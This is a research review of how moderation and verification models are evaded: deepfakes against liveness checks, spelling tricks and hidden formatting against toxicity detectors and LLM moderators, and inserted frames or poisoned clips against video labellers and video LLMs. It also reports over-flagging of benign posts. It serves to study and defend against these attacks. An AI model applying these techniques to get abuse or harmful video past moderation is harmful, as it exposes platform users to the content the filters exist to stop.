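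The experiment shows that these models fail to detect a picture on a good laptop screen, but not that a reflection would help a living attacker. The face behind the reflection was a picture on a laptop screen, which a liveness check should reject anyway. Without the reflection, the models passed 89.75% to 95% of such pictures, and the reflection made two of the three models more likely to reject them.

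Impersonation rates were low too. Five open-source face recognition models, with thresholds set to accept 5% of ordinary impostors, matched between 0.5% and 9.3% of frames to the reflected face. An identity check would normally use a far stricter threshold. The one in the first government round accepted one impostor in 10,000. Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggest that an attacker could change the reflection in real time to answer a challenge, but they did not test this or attack any commercial system.

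### Unpredictable challenges

In LiveBugger's tests, asking users to make random movements failed to stop deepfakes because the services mostly checked only that the movements were correct. A more promising approach is to request movements that are hard for deepfake software to render, then check the video for errors. A swapped face may flicker or break up at the edges when the head turns far to one side or a hand passes in front of it.

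In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on two public face-swapping tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. Six volunteers completed 36 sessions as themselves and 72 as someone else. The swapped video entered through a virtual camera, which is software that appears to other programs as a real camera. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine random actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. An existing deepfake detector, not trained on either tool, scored the video throughout.

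The researchers measured the detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 across the actions. The complete system let through two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and refused four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). The researchers left out sessions that timed out, so in use the system would turn away some more genuine users and attackers.

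Making facial expressions did not clearly improve detection, and covering part of the face made FaceFusion harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for sitting still. This is probably because FaceFusion was running with an option that recognises a hand in front of the face and leaves it out of the swap, although the researchers did not repeat the test with the option switched off. An action that exposes current deepfakes may therefore do little against later software.

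A delayed response can also reveal an attacker. Attack sessions took about a second longer to complete each action, partly because the software needed time to generate the face. The delay alone had an AUC of 0.732, too low to decide a case, and faster hardware could shorten it. Tang and Zhou (2018), in *Face Flashing*, proposed a challenge that leaves the attacker much less time. The phone's screen flashes random patterns of light, and the camera checks their reflection from the face. A real face reflects the light at once and in a way that depends on its shape, so a forger would have to compute the right reflection and display it without a noticeable delay. The method was 98.8% accurate overall in their tests, but those tests predate the tools that Firc and colleagues used.

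Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, reports that Ping An detected deepfakes with over 96% accuracy in a trial scheme run by Hong Kong's banking regulator. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of security, because it combines missed attacks with false alarms. If one session in a hundred were fake, a detector that accepted everyone would be 99% accurate.

### Checking the camera and the phone

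Some defences against feed injection examine where the video came from rather than the face. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) proposes a detector that tries to establish, without visual cues, whether the video comes from a physical camera or from software. The detector complements a liveness check, since an attacker can still show a mask to a physical camera.

Laboratories have begun to test products against injection separately. FaceTec (2025), a vendor, reports that its software rejected all 48 injection attacks tried by the laboratory BixeLab, which used virtual cameras, programs that imitate a phone, and tampering with the connection to the server. A second laboratory, Ingenium, tried more than 40 types of attack on the Android version. The software rejected them all, and none of Ingenium's masks passed. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*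 (Burt, 2026) reports a perfect result for Idemia as well.

These results are encouraging, but 48 failures do not prove that an attack never works. Even if the attempts were a random sample, a true success rate as high as 6% would produce 48 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The sample was not random, because a laboratory can only try the methods it knows. Vendors also have little reason to publicise tests they failed. A perfect score against injection does not cover masks and screens, and Idemia's active system accepted 3.3% of presentation attacks in the government test.

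Incode, another vendor, concluded that phone apps give materially better protection than browsers, according to Biometric Update's *Incode mobile identity verification posts zero bypasses in adversarial testing*. An app can use the phone's security features to check that nobody has modified the device, while a web page has less access to the hardware. Incode sells such apps, but the argument is plausible.

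A phone that passes as unmodified may still be under the attacker's control. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a demonstration in which an altered Android phone fed an identity app a prepared video instead of the live camera picture. The paper explores using the small movements recorded by the phone's motion sensors during a selfie as an additional signal. An attacker would then need a plausible recording of the phone's movements as well as a convincing face. However, Wang, Luo and Lau found that sensor data collected to expose imitation phones was useless when the attacker used a real one. Someone who controls the phone may also be able to falsify its sensor readings.

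## How do abusive comments get past toxicity detectors?

A toxicity detector is a model that scores how abusive a text is. Websites use these detectors to block comments or to choose which ones human moderators should read. An attacker can submit altered text directly, but human readers still have to understand the insult. Attackers therefore look for changes that affect the detector's score but hardly affect a person's understanding.

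### How Perspective scored comments

Much of the research concerns Perspective, a free service by Google and its technology incubator Jigsaw. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes how the developers collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them from "very toxic" to "very healthy". They defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it was likely to make someone leave the discussion. They then used the ratings to train a model that gives any text a toxicity score between 0 and 100%.

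Each website decided what to do with the score. The New York Times planned to have Perspective flag abusive comments for its human moderators. A small blog might delete every comment scoring above a threshold, although Jigsaw advised against leaving decisions to the model alone. By 2021 Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). Jigsaw is now retiring Perspective.

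### Nine sentences from a demonstration site

Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington had access to Perspective only through its demonstration site, where visitors could type in a sentence and see its score. The university says the site launched on 23 February 2017. The researchers took nine abusive sentences that the site offered as examples and altered the insulting words by trial and error until the score dropped. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or put dots or spaces between letters.

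The nine originals scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered versions between 2% and 20%. The researchers also negated the insults, which should have made the sentences much less toxic, but these versions still scored between 65% and 84%. Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Original sentence | Original score | Altered insult | Negated insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you think differently you're an idiot" (end of a longer comment) | 84% | "idiiot": 20% | "not an idiot": 73% |
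| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer..." | 86% | "st.upid": 2% | "not stupid": 74% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | "stuipd": 17% | "not stupid": 83% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | "mo.ron": 13% | "not a moron": 65% |

Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. A website would have needed a threshold of 84% to accept all nine negated sentences, and that threshold would also have let through four of the nine original insults. Blocking all nine altered insults would have required a threshold below 2%.

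Hosseini and colleagues also found that a change that lowered one sentence's toxicity score lowered the scores of other sentences too. An attacker could therefore compile a dictionary of spellings that work, which others could copy without trial and error. This weakens one of the defences they suggest, temporarily blocking users after several failed attempts, because someone who copies a known spelling may not fail at all, and an attacker can test spellings on the public demonstration site.

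The experiment shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. It used only nine sentences, and the researchers report only successful alterations. They mention that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes, so a commenter's first misspelling might well have failed. The tests also cover three days at most, because the manuscript is dated 25 February.

### Why one letter matters

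A neural network calculates with numbers, so software must first split a text into units and replace each unit with numbers. *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection* (Wunderlin, 2022) cites a report that one version of Perspective did this with GloVe, a method that assigns a list of numbers to each word in a fixed vocabulary. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so the model can treat "idiot" and "moron" alike. But "idiiot" is probably not in the vocabulary, in which case the model can detect only that the text contains an unknown word.

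In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues found that Perspective gave most of the misspelled or random words they entered the same score, 34%. A model that treated all unknown words alike would produce this result.

Spaces usually mark where a word ends, so removing them turns "you are an idiot" into one long unknown word, and adding one after every letter turns it into a row of single letters. People can read either version with little trouble.

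Many newer models avoid unknown words by splitting rare words into several tokens. The word "idiiot" might become "id", "ii" and "ot". All three pieces are in the vocabulary, but none is an insult, so the model must have learned what they mean together. A model trained on enough misspelled text can learn this, which is probably one reason large language models handle typing errors better.

*Bad Characters* (2022) covers attacks that use characters a computer can distinguish but people can't. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", which look the same, and for invisible characters. A reader would notice the dot in "st.upid", but a comment with an invisible character can look exactly like the original.

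### Removing spaces and adding "love"

The 2017 attack relied on choosing a suitable change for each insult. Gröndahl and colleagues showed in *All You Need Is "Love"* (2018) that much cruder changes, which a program can apply to any text, also work. As Wunderlin explains, they used six: adding typos, replacing letters with digits, removing all spaces, adding a few spaces, putting spaces between all letters, and removing all spaces and then adding the word "love" at the end. Every English hate speech detector they tested was vulnerable, to varying degrees.

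Adding "love" works for a different reason from misspelling words. If a detector weighs all the words in a text, a friendly word can offset an abusive one. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that this is the wrong approach, because a threat is still a threat when its author adds something nice. Removing the spaces makes the trick more effective, since "love" may then be the only word the model recognises.

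Wunderlin repeated the six changes on two German-language detectors, one of them Perspective. The changes still strongly affected both, especially when she removed all spaces, put spaces between letters or replaced letters with digits. Perspective was moving to a new model at the time, but its German service still ran on the old one.

Attackers can also automate the search for changes that mislead a detector. In 2018 Jain and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for a set of Facebook comments and trained a surrogate model on them. They then computed which features of a text to alter to mislead the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues used the same approach on images, but a comment can't change by a fraction of a letter, so the computed change has to be turned back into readable text.

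### Four ways to repair a detector

Hosseini and colleagues suggested running a spell checker before the detector. They didn't test it, and they warned that it might cause more false alarms. A surname or slang word may be closer in spelling to an insult than to any other word in the dictionary, and the spell checker would then put the insult into a harmless comment. Ordinary spell checking also does little about an insult written as separate letters.

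Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tested a more specialised filter. It searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of abusive terms, allowing for look-alike symbols, repeated letters and inserted punctuation. For example, it replaces "!d10ts" with "idiots" and then passes the corrected comment to Perspective.

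They took 24 abusive comments from Perspective's site and generated 1,000 altered versions of each at two levels of distortion. Perspective's average score fell to about 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments with the lighter distortion and for 22 with the heavier. The filter brought the average back to within 0.03 of the original score for all but three comments at the lighter level and all but four at the heavier one. The largest remaining drop was 0.26. Processing took about twice as long.

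The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested the filter on the same 24 comments they used to build its word list. On a real website, some insults would not be on the list. The test also included no harmless comments, so it can't show how often the filter would find an insult where there is none. An attacker who knew about the filter could also swap letters. The researchers left this to future work, even though "stuipd" had already worked in 2017.

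Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with the correct label, so that the model learns to recognise them. The model may not need to see every variant of every word, which Hosseini and colleagues doubted was possible. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023) reports that adversarial training made a detector more robust even against attacks that were not part of the training. Without adversarial training, the paper's own attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in some settings. That attack makes small changes to the words of a text, so the result does not show how well such training works against dots and invisible characters.

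The remaining option is to change how the model processes text, as Jigsaw did in 2022 when it introduced a version of Perspective that works on characters instead of whole words. Such a model may learn that "idiiot" is related to "idiot" because the two strings differ by only one letter. The change does not help with abuse that depends on meaning. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested Perspective after the update on a new set of difficult texts and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxicity.

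### Automated attacks on newer detectors

Two studies from 2026 tested updated detectors against programs that automatically alter text. DeepWordBug misspells words, TextFooler replaces them with similar ones, and TextBugger, published in 2019, does both. The programs' success rates differed greatly between the two studies.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study on sets of 120 hateful texts written by language models. The detectors had caught every text in the new sets before any alteration. The DeepWordBug attack got 71% of the original study's texts past OpenAI's current moderation model, and 67% of a new random sample. The new sample is the fairer test, because the original one included six texts that OpenAI's older model had accepted unaltered. On average, attacks succeeded only about five percentage points less often against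 OpenAI's current model than against the older one.

Most of these attacks needed more than 100 queries per text. Few people would send that many by hand to post one insult, but a program could send 100 in less than two minutes, because Perspective's free service allowed one query a second.

An attacker can avoid most queries to a detector by training a surrogate model to imitate it. Becker and colleagues trained surrogates on the detectors' outputs for a large set of texts. The surrogates agreed with the real detectors on 92% to 95% of test texts, and attacks prepared on them often worked on the real detectors with few further queries.

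An attack succeeds only if the text that gets past the detector is still abusive. Becker and colleagues checked this by hand on samples of ten texts. They judged 70% to 100% of each sample to be as hateful as before, except when a language model had paraphrased the texts. Of ten paraphrases that got past Perspective, five no longer attacked the same group and four were no longer hateful. Replacing words causes a similar problem if the program replaces the group's name. When the researchers prevented TextFooler from doing this, its success rate fell by about nine percentage points and it needed a third more queries.

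In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of attack against 13 moderation systems and found them much less effective. The shares of texts that got through were:

| System | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 32.4% | 32.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 18.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.2% | 5.2% |

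Even these figures overstate the effect of the alterations, because they include texts that the systems also missed in their original form. Perspective missed between 6% and 38% of the unaltered texts, depending on the kind of abuse, so the misspellings may have raised its miss rate only slightly.

One study found that DeepWordBug succeeded against OpenAI's model 67% to 71% of the time, and the other found a rate of 18.5%. The studies used different texts, and those used by Yang and colleagues were at most ten words long. The number of queries may also matter. A commenter who tries a misspelling once will probably fail more often against a current system than in 2017, but a program that can query the same system a hundred times still has a good chance of getting a comment through.

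### "Not an idiot"

A negated insult, such as "not an idiot", causes the opposite error, a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the detector has learned which words tend to appear in abusive comments, so it flags "idiot" even when "not" comes before it.

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2023), in *Not-in-Perspective*, built a test set by inserting "not" before the toxic words in 800 comments. Perspective rated only 0.3% of the results as non-toxic. They then tried to correct the score with a rule that treats "not" as it works in logic:

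> T = w₁·T₁ + w₂·(1 − T₂) + ...

The method splits a comment into parts and scores each one with Perspective. T₁ is the score of a part without negation, and T₂ is the score of a part that "not" applies to. Each part's weight w is its share of the words in the comment. For example, Perspective gave "not an idiot" a score of 0.932, so the method counts it as 1 − 0.932 = 0.068. This lowered the score of the whole comment from 0.80 to 0.107. If a negated part scores below 0.5, the method keeps the original score, because inverting it would make a harmless phrase such as "not changing" count as toxic.

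With this rule, 82% to 87% of the negated comments were classified as non-toxic. But the test counted every negated comment as harmless, so a detector that accepted everything would have scored 100%. Some of the comments were probably still rude, since putting "not" in front of one swear word leaves any other insults in place. Alexiou and Mertoguno also did not test whether the rule lets real abuse through. An attacker who knew about the rule could try "you are not just an idiot", where the insult follows a "not" that doesn't cancel it.

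The paper appeared online in February 2026, but it was presented in July 2023 and cites web pages accessed in April 2022. It therefore provides little evidence of how detectors handle negation today.

### What commercial services miss and wrongly flag

Detectors also make many errors on texts that nobody altered to fool them. For the 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They used four collections of texts that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless. Three of the collections contain texts written by people, and the table gives the results for two of those. Civil Comments has longer comments with mostly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus has social media posts that often only imply prejudice.

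| Service | Explicit: missed | Explicit: false alarms | Implied: missed | Implied: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

Google's service, which is separate from Perspective, missed almost no explicit abuse, but only because it also flagged most harmless comments. All five services missed far more abuse when it was implied, though Google's miss rate rose from a very low starting point. On ToxiGen, a collection written by a language model in which the hate is implied, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hate and had a false alarm rate of 1.2%. A lower threshold would have caught more, since Perspective's scores had an AUC of 0.83 and so contained useful information that the threshold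 left unused.

To find out what caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the score and then read a sample of the misjudged texts. Unusual spellings explained at most 3% of the missed texts they examined, whereas implied hate explained 19% to 28%. Misspellings may still work, since the collections contain few deliberate ones, but the results suggest that an author who avoids insulting words has a good chance of evading detection. Positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" also helped hateful texts to pass, much as "love" did in 2018. Negation was a minor cause of false alarms, at 5% for Perspective, 2% for Microsoft and none for the other three.

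Merely mentioning a minority was a much bigger cause of errors. In one collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the texts were hateful, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The researchers also took sentences that mentioned a minority and replaced the minority term with its majority counterpart. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term. The services also tended to flag comments that quoted abuse to object to it.

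### Moderation by large language models

Websites are increasingly replacing specialised detectors with large language models, which can follow a written policy and take context into account. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested three of these models on 5,080 unaltered YouTube comments. GPT-4.1 found 84% of the harmful comments, Gemini 1.5 Pro 88% and Claude 3 Opus 72%. Claude wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the harmless comments, and 23% of the comments that Gemini flagged were harmless. All three had trouble with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. Much stronger models have since come out.

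Language models are harder to fool with misspellings, as the low rates for GPT-4o and Gemini show, but Yang and colleagues found another weakness. They hid short abusive messages among the words of friendly customer reviews and used layout and formatting to make the messages stand out to a reader. A moderation system processes the text as a sequence of tokens, so it misses much of what a reader sees.

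In the arrangement that worked best on people, 92% of participants recognised the hidden message. GPT-4o detected 89% to 100% of the messages on their own, depending on the kind of abuse, but only 2% to 4% of the hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's detection rate fell from at least 92% to between 7% and 12%. With up to three attempts per message, the attack's success rate reached 100% on some systems. This was also possible without highlighting, which some platforms, such as Reddit, don't offer.

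The messages came from a research collection rather than real user comments. Study participants may also look more carefully than people scrolling through reviews, so fewer readers might notice the abuse in practice. A better language model would not necessarily solve the problem if it still received only the text and not its appearance. A system that examined an image of the comment as displayed would at least have the same information as the reader.

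A person can also mislead a language model without changing the comment. In some moderation systems, the model makes a first judgement, a human reviewer comments on it, and the model decides again. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, gave models feedback that argued for the wrong answer. On one collection of social media posts, the most effective kind of feedback lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 63% and Gemini 2.5's from 85% to 44%. Simply telling GPT-5.1 that it was wrong lowered its accuracy only to 81%. It switched to the wrong answer much more often when the feedback included a misleading argument and a shifted definition of hate.

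For most of the models, it was easier to get a harmless post flagged than a hateful one accepted. Warning the models about such feedback, or asking them to reason step by step, reduced the effect without removing it. A dishonest reviewer could use this attack directly, but an ordinary commenter could use it only if the website passes user feedback to the model, such as an appeal against a deleted comment.

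Detectors also still raise false alarms. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups also use among themselves, often with pride or affection. Members of those groups had judged whether each post was derogatory. No system reliably matched their judgments. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every friendly use. Calling every post friendly would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt explained the difference between derogatory and friendly uses.

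Such an explanation does not always improve a model's judgement. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that friendly uses of a slur do not break the rules, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for friendly posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It made fewer false alarms largely because it had become more lenient overall, so it was also more likely to miss real abuse.

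## How can a video be labelled as something viewers do not see?

A comment filter usually processes the whole comment, but a video service analyses only a small share of a video's frames. An attacker who knows which frames those are can change only them, so the service labels the video based on the changed frames while viewers see mostly the original ones. Newer services based on language models can also fail to mention violent scenes that any viewer would notice.

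### Labels, shots and frames

A labelling service names the objects, places and activities in a video. Videos often show 24 to 60 frames per second, and Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels* describes labels for single frames, for shots, and for longer segments such as the whole video. A shot is a stretch that one camera filmed without a break. Software finds shots by looking for abrupt changes from one frame to the next. Labels on each shot let people search hours of footage for a particular event.

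An hour of video at 25 frames per second contains 90,000 frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the service samples one frame per second, it has to label only 3,600.

### The building and the car

Hosseini and colleagues tested Google's Cloud Video Intelligence service in April 2017, soon after its release. They had only black-box access, so they could see the labels and confidence scores it returned but did not know the list of possible labels.

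The researchers first submitted the same video several times. The labels, scores and shot changes were identical each time, so the service was not choosing frames at random. They then made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building, and replaced one frame per second with a picture of a car.

| Video | Labels from the service |
|---|---|
| Building in every frame | Building, Classical architecture, Facade, Courthouse and others |
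| Car in the first frame of each second | Audi, Vehicle, Car, Sedan and others, all about cars |
| Car in the second frame of each second | Building, Classical architecture, Facade, Courthouse and others |

Putting the car in the third frame or any later one had no more effect than putting it in the second frame. Hosseini and colleagues inferred that the service labelled only the first frame of every second. They repeated the test on videos that differed in length, frame rate, quality and compression format, and got the same result.

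The service's shot detector did respond to the other frames. It divided every altered video into 60 shots, one per second, wherever the car was. But the service labelled all 60 shots as buildings unless the car was in the first frame. Few genuine videos have a cut exactly once a second, so Google already had a signal that could have exposed the attack.

### From an animal film to an Audi

Hosseini and colleagues then took three sample videos from Google's own website and inserted a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop into the first frame of every second. In all 12 combinations, the top label matched the inserted picture, with 95% to 99% confidence. The service labelled a film about animals "Audi" with 98% confidence. With other pictures inserted, it labelled the same film "Pasta" or "Laptop".

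The inserted frames can also come from another video. The service then gives both videos the same labels, although they share only one frame per second. An attacker could use this to get a forbidden video past a filter that relies on labels, or to make an unrelated video appear in searches for a popular event. Filters that match uploads against known banned or copyrighted videos don't rely on these labels.

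Viewers might notice the inserted picture. At 25 frames per second, it is on screen for 40 milliseconds, and Hosseini and colleagues cite research that people need about 50 milliseconds to comprehend an image. But they also cite a study that found people can detect the meaning of pictures shown for only 13 milliseconds each. Hosseini and colleagues report no test with viewers, and even someone who can't identify the car may see a flicker every second.

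They therefore looked for less noticeable versions of the attack. When they inserted the picture once every two seconds, the service still returned only labels about that picture. In the group's original demonstration, as described by the University of Washington, inserting a picture of an Audi at this rate made the animal film appear to be mostly about the car. Half of the sampled frames still showed animals, so the service can't have just reported whatever most frames contained. The car may have had more influence on the labels because its picture was the same every time, while the animal scenes varied. At even lower rates, some videos received labels for both the original content and the inserted picture.

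In another version, Hosseini and colleagues blended 25% of the picture with 75% of the sampled frame. The labels were still only about the inserted picture. In an untargeted attack, they also got irrelevant labels without inserting a picture, by setting 5% of the pixels in each sampled frame to an extreme value of 0 or 255.

These last two versions show a weakness in the model as well as in the sampling, because a person who saw only the sampled frames would probably still recognise animals behind a faint car or a little noise.

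The service resisted ordinary adversarial examples. Random noise fooled it but finely computed changes did not, the reverse of what Szegedy and colleagues had found in the laboratory. Hosseini and colleagues could not compute the changes for Google's model, and they expected video compression to remove much of the fine pattern. But they mention the test only in a footnote, without saying how they made the examples or how many they tried. The test does not show that the service would resist changes refined through many queries.

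Changing the soundtrack was an even easier way to get past a filter. Videos with the same pictures but different sound got the same results, so an attacker could have put forbidden audio into a harmless video.

### Hiding and inventing cuts

Shot detection needed a different attack because sampling one frame per second did not apply to it. Hosseini and colleagues wrote their own shot detector to use as a surrogate. For each frame, it makes a histogram, which counts how many pixels have each shade of grey from 0 to 255. It then adds up the differences from the previous frame:

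> v_t = Σ |H_t(g) − H_t−1(g)|

H_t(g) is the number of pixels in frame t with shade g, and the sum runs over all shades. The detector reports a new shot where v_t has a peak above 30,000. A pixel that changes shade lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so it adds at most 2 to the sum. In a frame of 300 by 500 pixels, the size of the altered videos, at least 15,000 pixels, a tenth of the picture, must change shade for the detector to report a new shot.

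The surrogate's results mostly matched Google's. To hide a cut, the researchers replaced the frames on either side of it with averages of their neighbouring frames, including more neighbours until v_t fell below the threshold. This turned the abrupt cut into a short fade. After they did this to every cut in the three sample videos, Google's service treated each video as a single shot.

Hosseini and colleagues could also make the service report a cut that did not exist. In a video that showed the same building throughout, they raised every pixel value in one frame by 10. The frame looked almost the same, but nearly every pixel had changed shade, and the service reported a new shot. With both methods, an attacker could choose where shots appeared to begin and end, and so disrupt searches for particular events. The researchers give surveillance footage as an example, but the attacker would first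 need a way to alter the recording.

### How much would random sampling help?

Hosseini and colleagues suggested that the service choose its frames at random, while keeping the rate of one per second. An attacker would no longer know where to put the false picture. If the attacker replaces K of the r frames in each second, and the service samples n seconds, the chance that at least one sample is false is:

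> P = 1 − (1 − K/r)ⁿ

If one frame is inserted every second in a video that runs at 25 frames per second, K/r is 1/25, or 4%. A one-minute video has 60 samples, and on average 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 of them are inserted frames. The chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.96⁶⁰, or about 91%. Random sampling therefore reduces the inserted picture to a small share of the samples but rarely excludes it. Whether that is enough to prevent a false label depends on how the service combines the frames.

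Hosseini and colleagues could not make Google sample frames at random, so they randomised the attack by replacing two randomly chosen frames in every second. This has the same effect as random sampling from a video with two false frames per second. In a one-minute video, about 4.8 of the 60 sampled frames would be false. The labels stayed mostly the same as for the original video, and none described the inserted picture. The earlier successful attack, which inserted one picture every two seconds, made half of the samples false. To do the same under random sampling, an attacker would have to replace about half of all frames, which viewers would be very likely to notice.

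But a service that ignores five false frames out of 60 may also ignore a real scene that lasts five seconds. This matters a great deal if the aim is to find a few seconds of violence, though hardly at all if the aim is to describe what a video is mainly about.

### Scenes that the model leaves out

A video language model answers questions about a video or summarises it in ordinary sentences. As in an audio-language model, an encoder prepares the input for the language model. It turns each sampled frame into a grid of tokens. The software often merges neighbouring tokens to stay within the model's input limit. For example, reducing a 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7 leaves a quarter of the tokens.

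Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, tested whether five open models would report harmful material. They started with 200 ordinary videos and ten harmful clips for each of three categories. They replaced four seconds of a video with a clip, showed the clip in a corner throughout, or laid it over the whole picture at 50% opacity. Then they asked the model directly whether the video contained violence, crime or pornography. The table gives the share of videos for which the models wrongly answered no.

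| Position of the clip | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four seconds, full picture | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Corner, whole video | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Transparent layer, whole video | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Sampling explains part of the first row. Suppose a model takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, including the first and last. The frames are eight seconds apart, so a four-second clip can fit entirely between two of them. If an uploader places the clip at random, the model misses it about half the time. The gaps grow with the length of the video. A model that takes 32 frames from an hour of video leaves gaps of almost two minutes, and would miss a one-minute scene about half the time.

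The models missed far more than half of the clips, so they must often have failed to report clips that appeared in sampled frames. Cao and colleagues list LLaVA-Video as sampling one frame per second. If they ran it at that rate, a four-second clip would have appeared in about four sampled frames, yet the model missed 95% of the clips. Clips in a corner or a transparent layer appeared in every sampled frame, and the models still missed most of them.

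Cao and colleagues blame token merging and the language model's tendency to underweight visual information. To test the second explanation, they compared LLaVA-Video with its own encoder, used alone as a classifier. The two recognised harmless videos about equally well, but the full model recognised far fewer harmful ones. The encoder's output therefore contained some information about the harmful content that did not affect the full model's answer.

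The size of the clip also mattered. In the main test, the corner clip had a fifth of the picture's height and width, covering only 4% of its area. When the researchers enlarged it to half the height and width, LLaVA-Video missed fewer than 20% of the clips in each category. Varying the transparent layer's opacity between 30% and 70% had little consistent effect. In 2017, a picture of a car at 25% strength in one frame per second had been enough to determine every label. The newer models were answering a different kind of question, but they are clearly not as sensitive to faint pictures as the older service was.

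A correct "yes" did not always mean that a model had found the clip. Cao and colleagues asked the model for the time, place and nature of the crime in some videos where it had answered yes. The time was wrong in all nine examples they present. For one video of less than three minutes, the model placed the event after 102 minutes.

The tests covered only models small enough to run on two graphics cards, and no commercial ones. Ten clips per category is also a small sample, because a single clip that is hard to recognise affects the results for many videos.

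### Letting the question choose the frames

One remedy is to select frames that are relevant to the user's question. The software first takes a larger pool of frames, perhaps one per second. A smaller model scores how well each frame matches the question, and only the best matches go to the video language model. If a moderator asks about violence, violent frames should score highest.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, tested three prompt-guided samplers with six models. On average, four-second clips evaded DKS 42% of the time, AKS 30% and FRAG 17%, compared with roughly 90% for evenly spaced sampling. DKS avoids choosing similar frames and AKS spreads its choices over the video, while FRAG considers only relevance, which makes it the hardest to evade in this way.

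The researchers then designed an attack on the relevance score, called PoisonVID. The attacker makes a faint alteration δ to the harmful clip, changing no colour value by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. The search for δ minimises the average relevance of the altered frames:

> L(δ) = (1 / hl) · Σ Σ r(f_j + δ, q_k)

Here f_j is one of the clip's h frames, q_k is one of l descriptions of the harmful event, and r is the relevance score. The attacker does not know what the moderator will ask, so the researchers had a video model describe the clip, generated about 50 paraphrases and used the five closest in meaning. They used BLIP, a published model, as a surrogate to compute the scores.

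With this alteration, the models failed to recognise the harmful event in 84% to 97% of videos, depending on the sampler and model. People could still recognise the clips. Further tests on AKS support the explanation that the harmful frames never reached the model. In 48 pairs of videos, AKS kept an average of 1.69 harmful frames from the unaltered clip and 0.71 from the altered one. A sampler that took evenly spaced frames kept an average of 0.92 from both.

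This does not explain the results for DKS, which scores frames with a different model, CLIP. The alteration barely changed CLIP's score (from 0.287 to 0.285), but the attack's average success against DKS rose from 42% to 90%. The alteration may also have made the frames harder for the video models to interpret, although the results for evenly spaced sampling show little sign of that.

Ordinary video processing weakened the attack. Platforms usually compress uploads again and store them at several resolutions. On AKS, the success rate fell from 94% to 83% after moderate compression, and to 46% when the researchers reduced the video to 360 lines. They did not test whether an attacker could compute an alteration that survives these steps.

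They recommend checking a random sample of the rejected frames, among other precautions. The benefit depends on the number checked. Suppose the sampler keeps 32 of the 120 frames pooled from a two-minute video and rejects 88, including all four harmful ones. A moderator who checks ten of the rejected frames has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one harmful frame. Checking all 88 would remove the risk but also most of the savings from sampling.

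Some newer models may not need this kind of sampler for short videos. Qwen3-VL, one of the six models tested, normally takes evenly spaced frames and can accept up to 2,048 of them. The researchers replaced its usual method with the samplers they wanted to attack.

### Cleaning the frames does not bring scenes back

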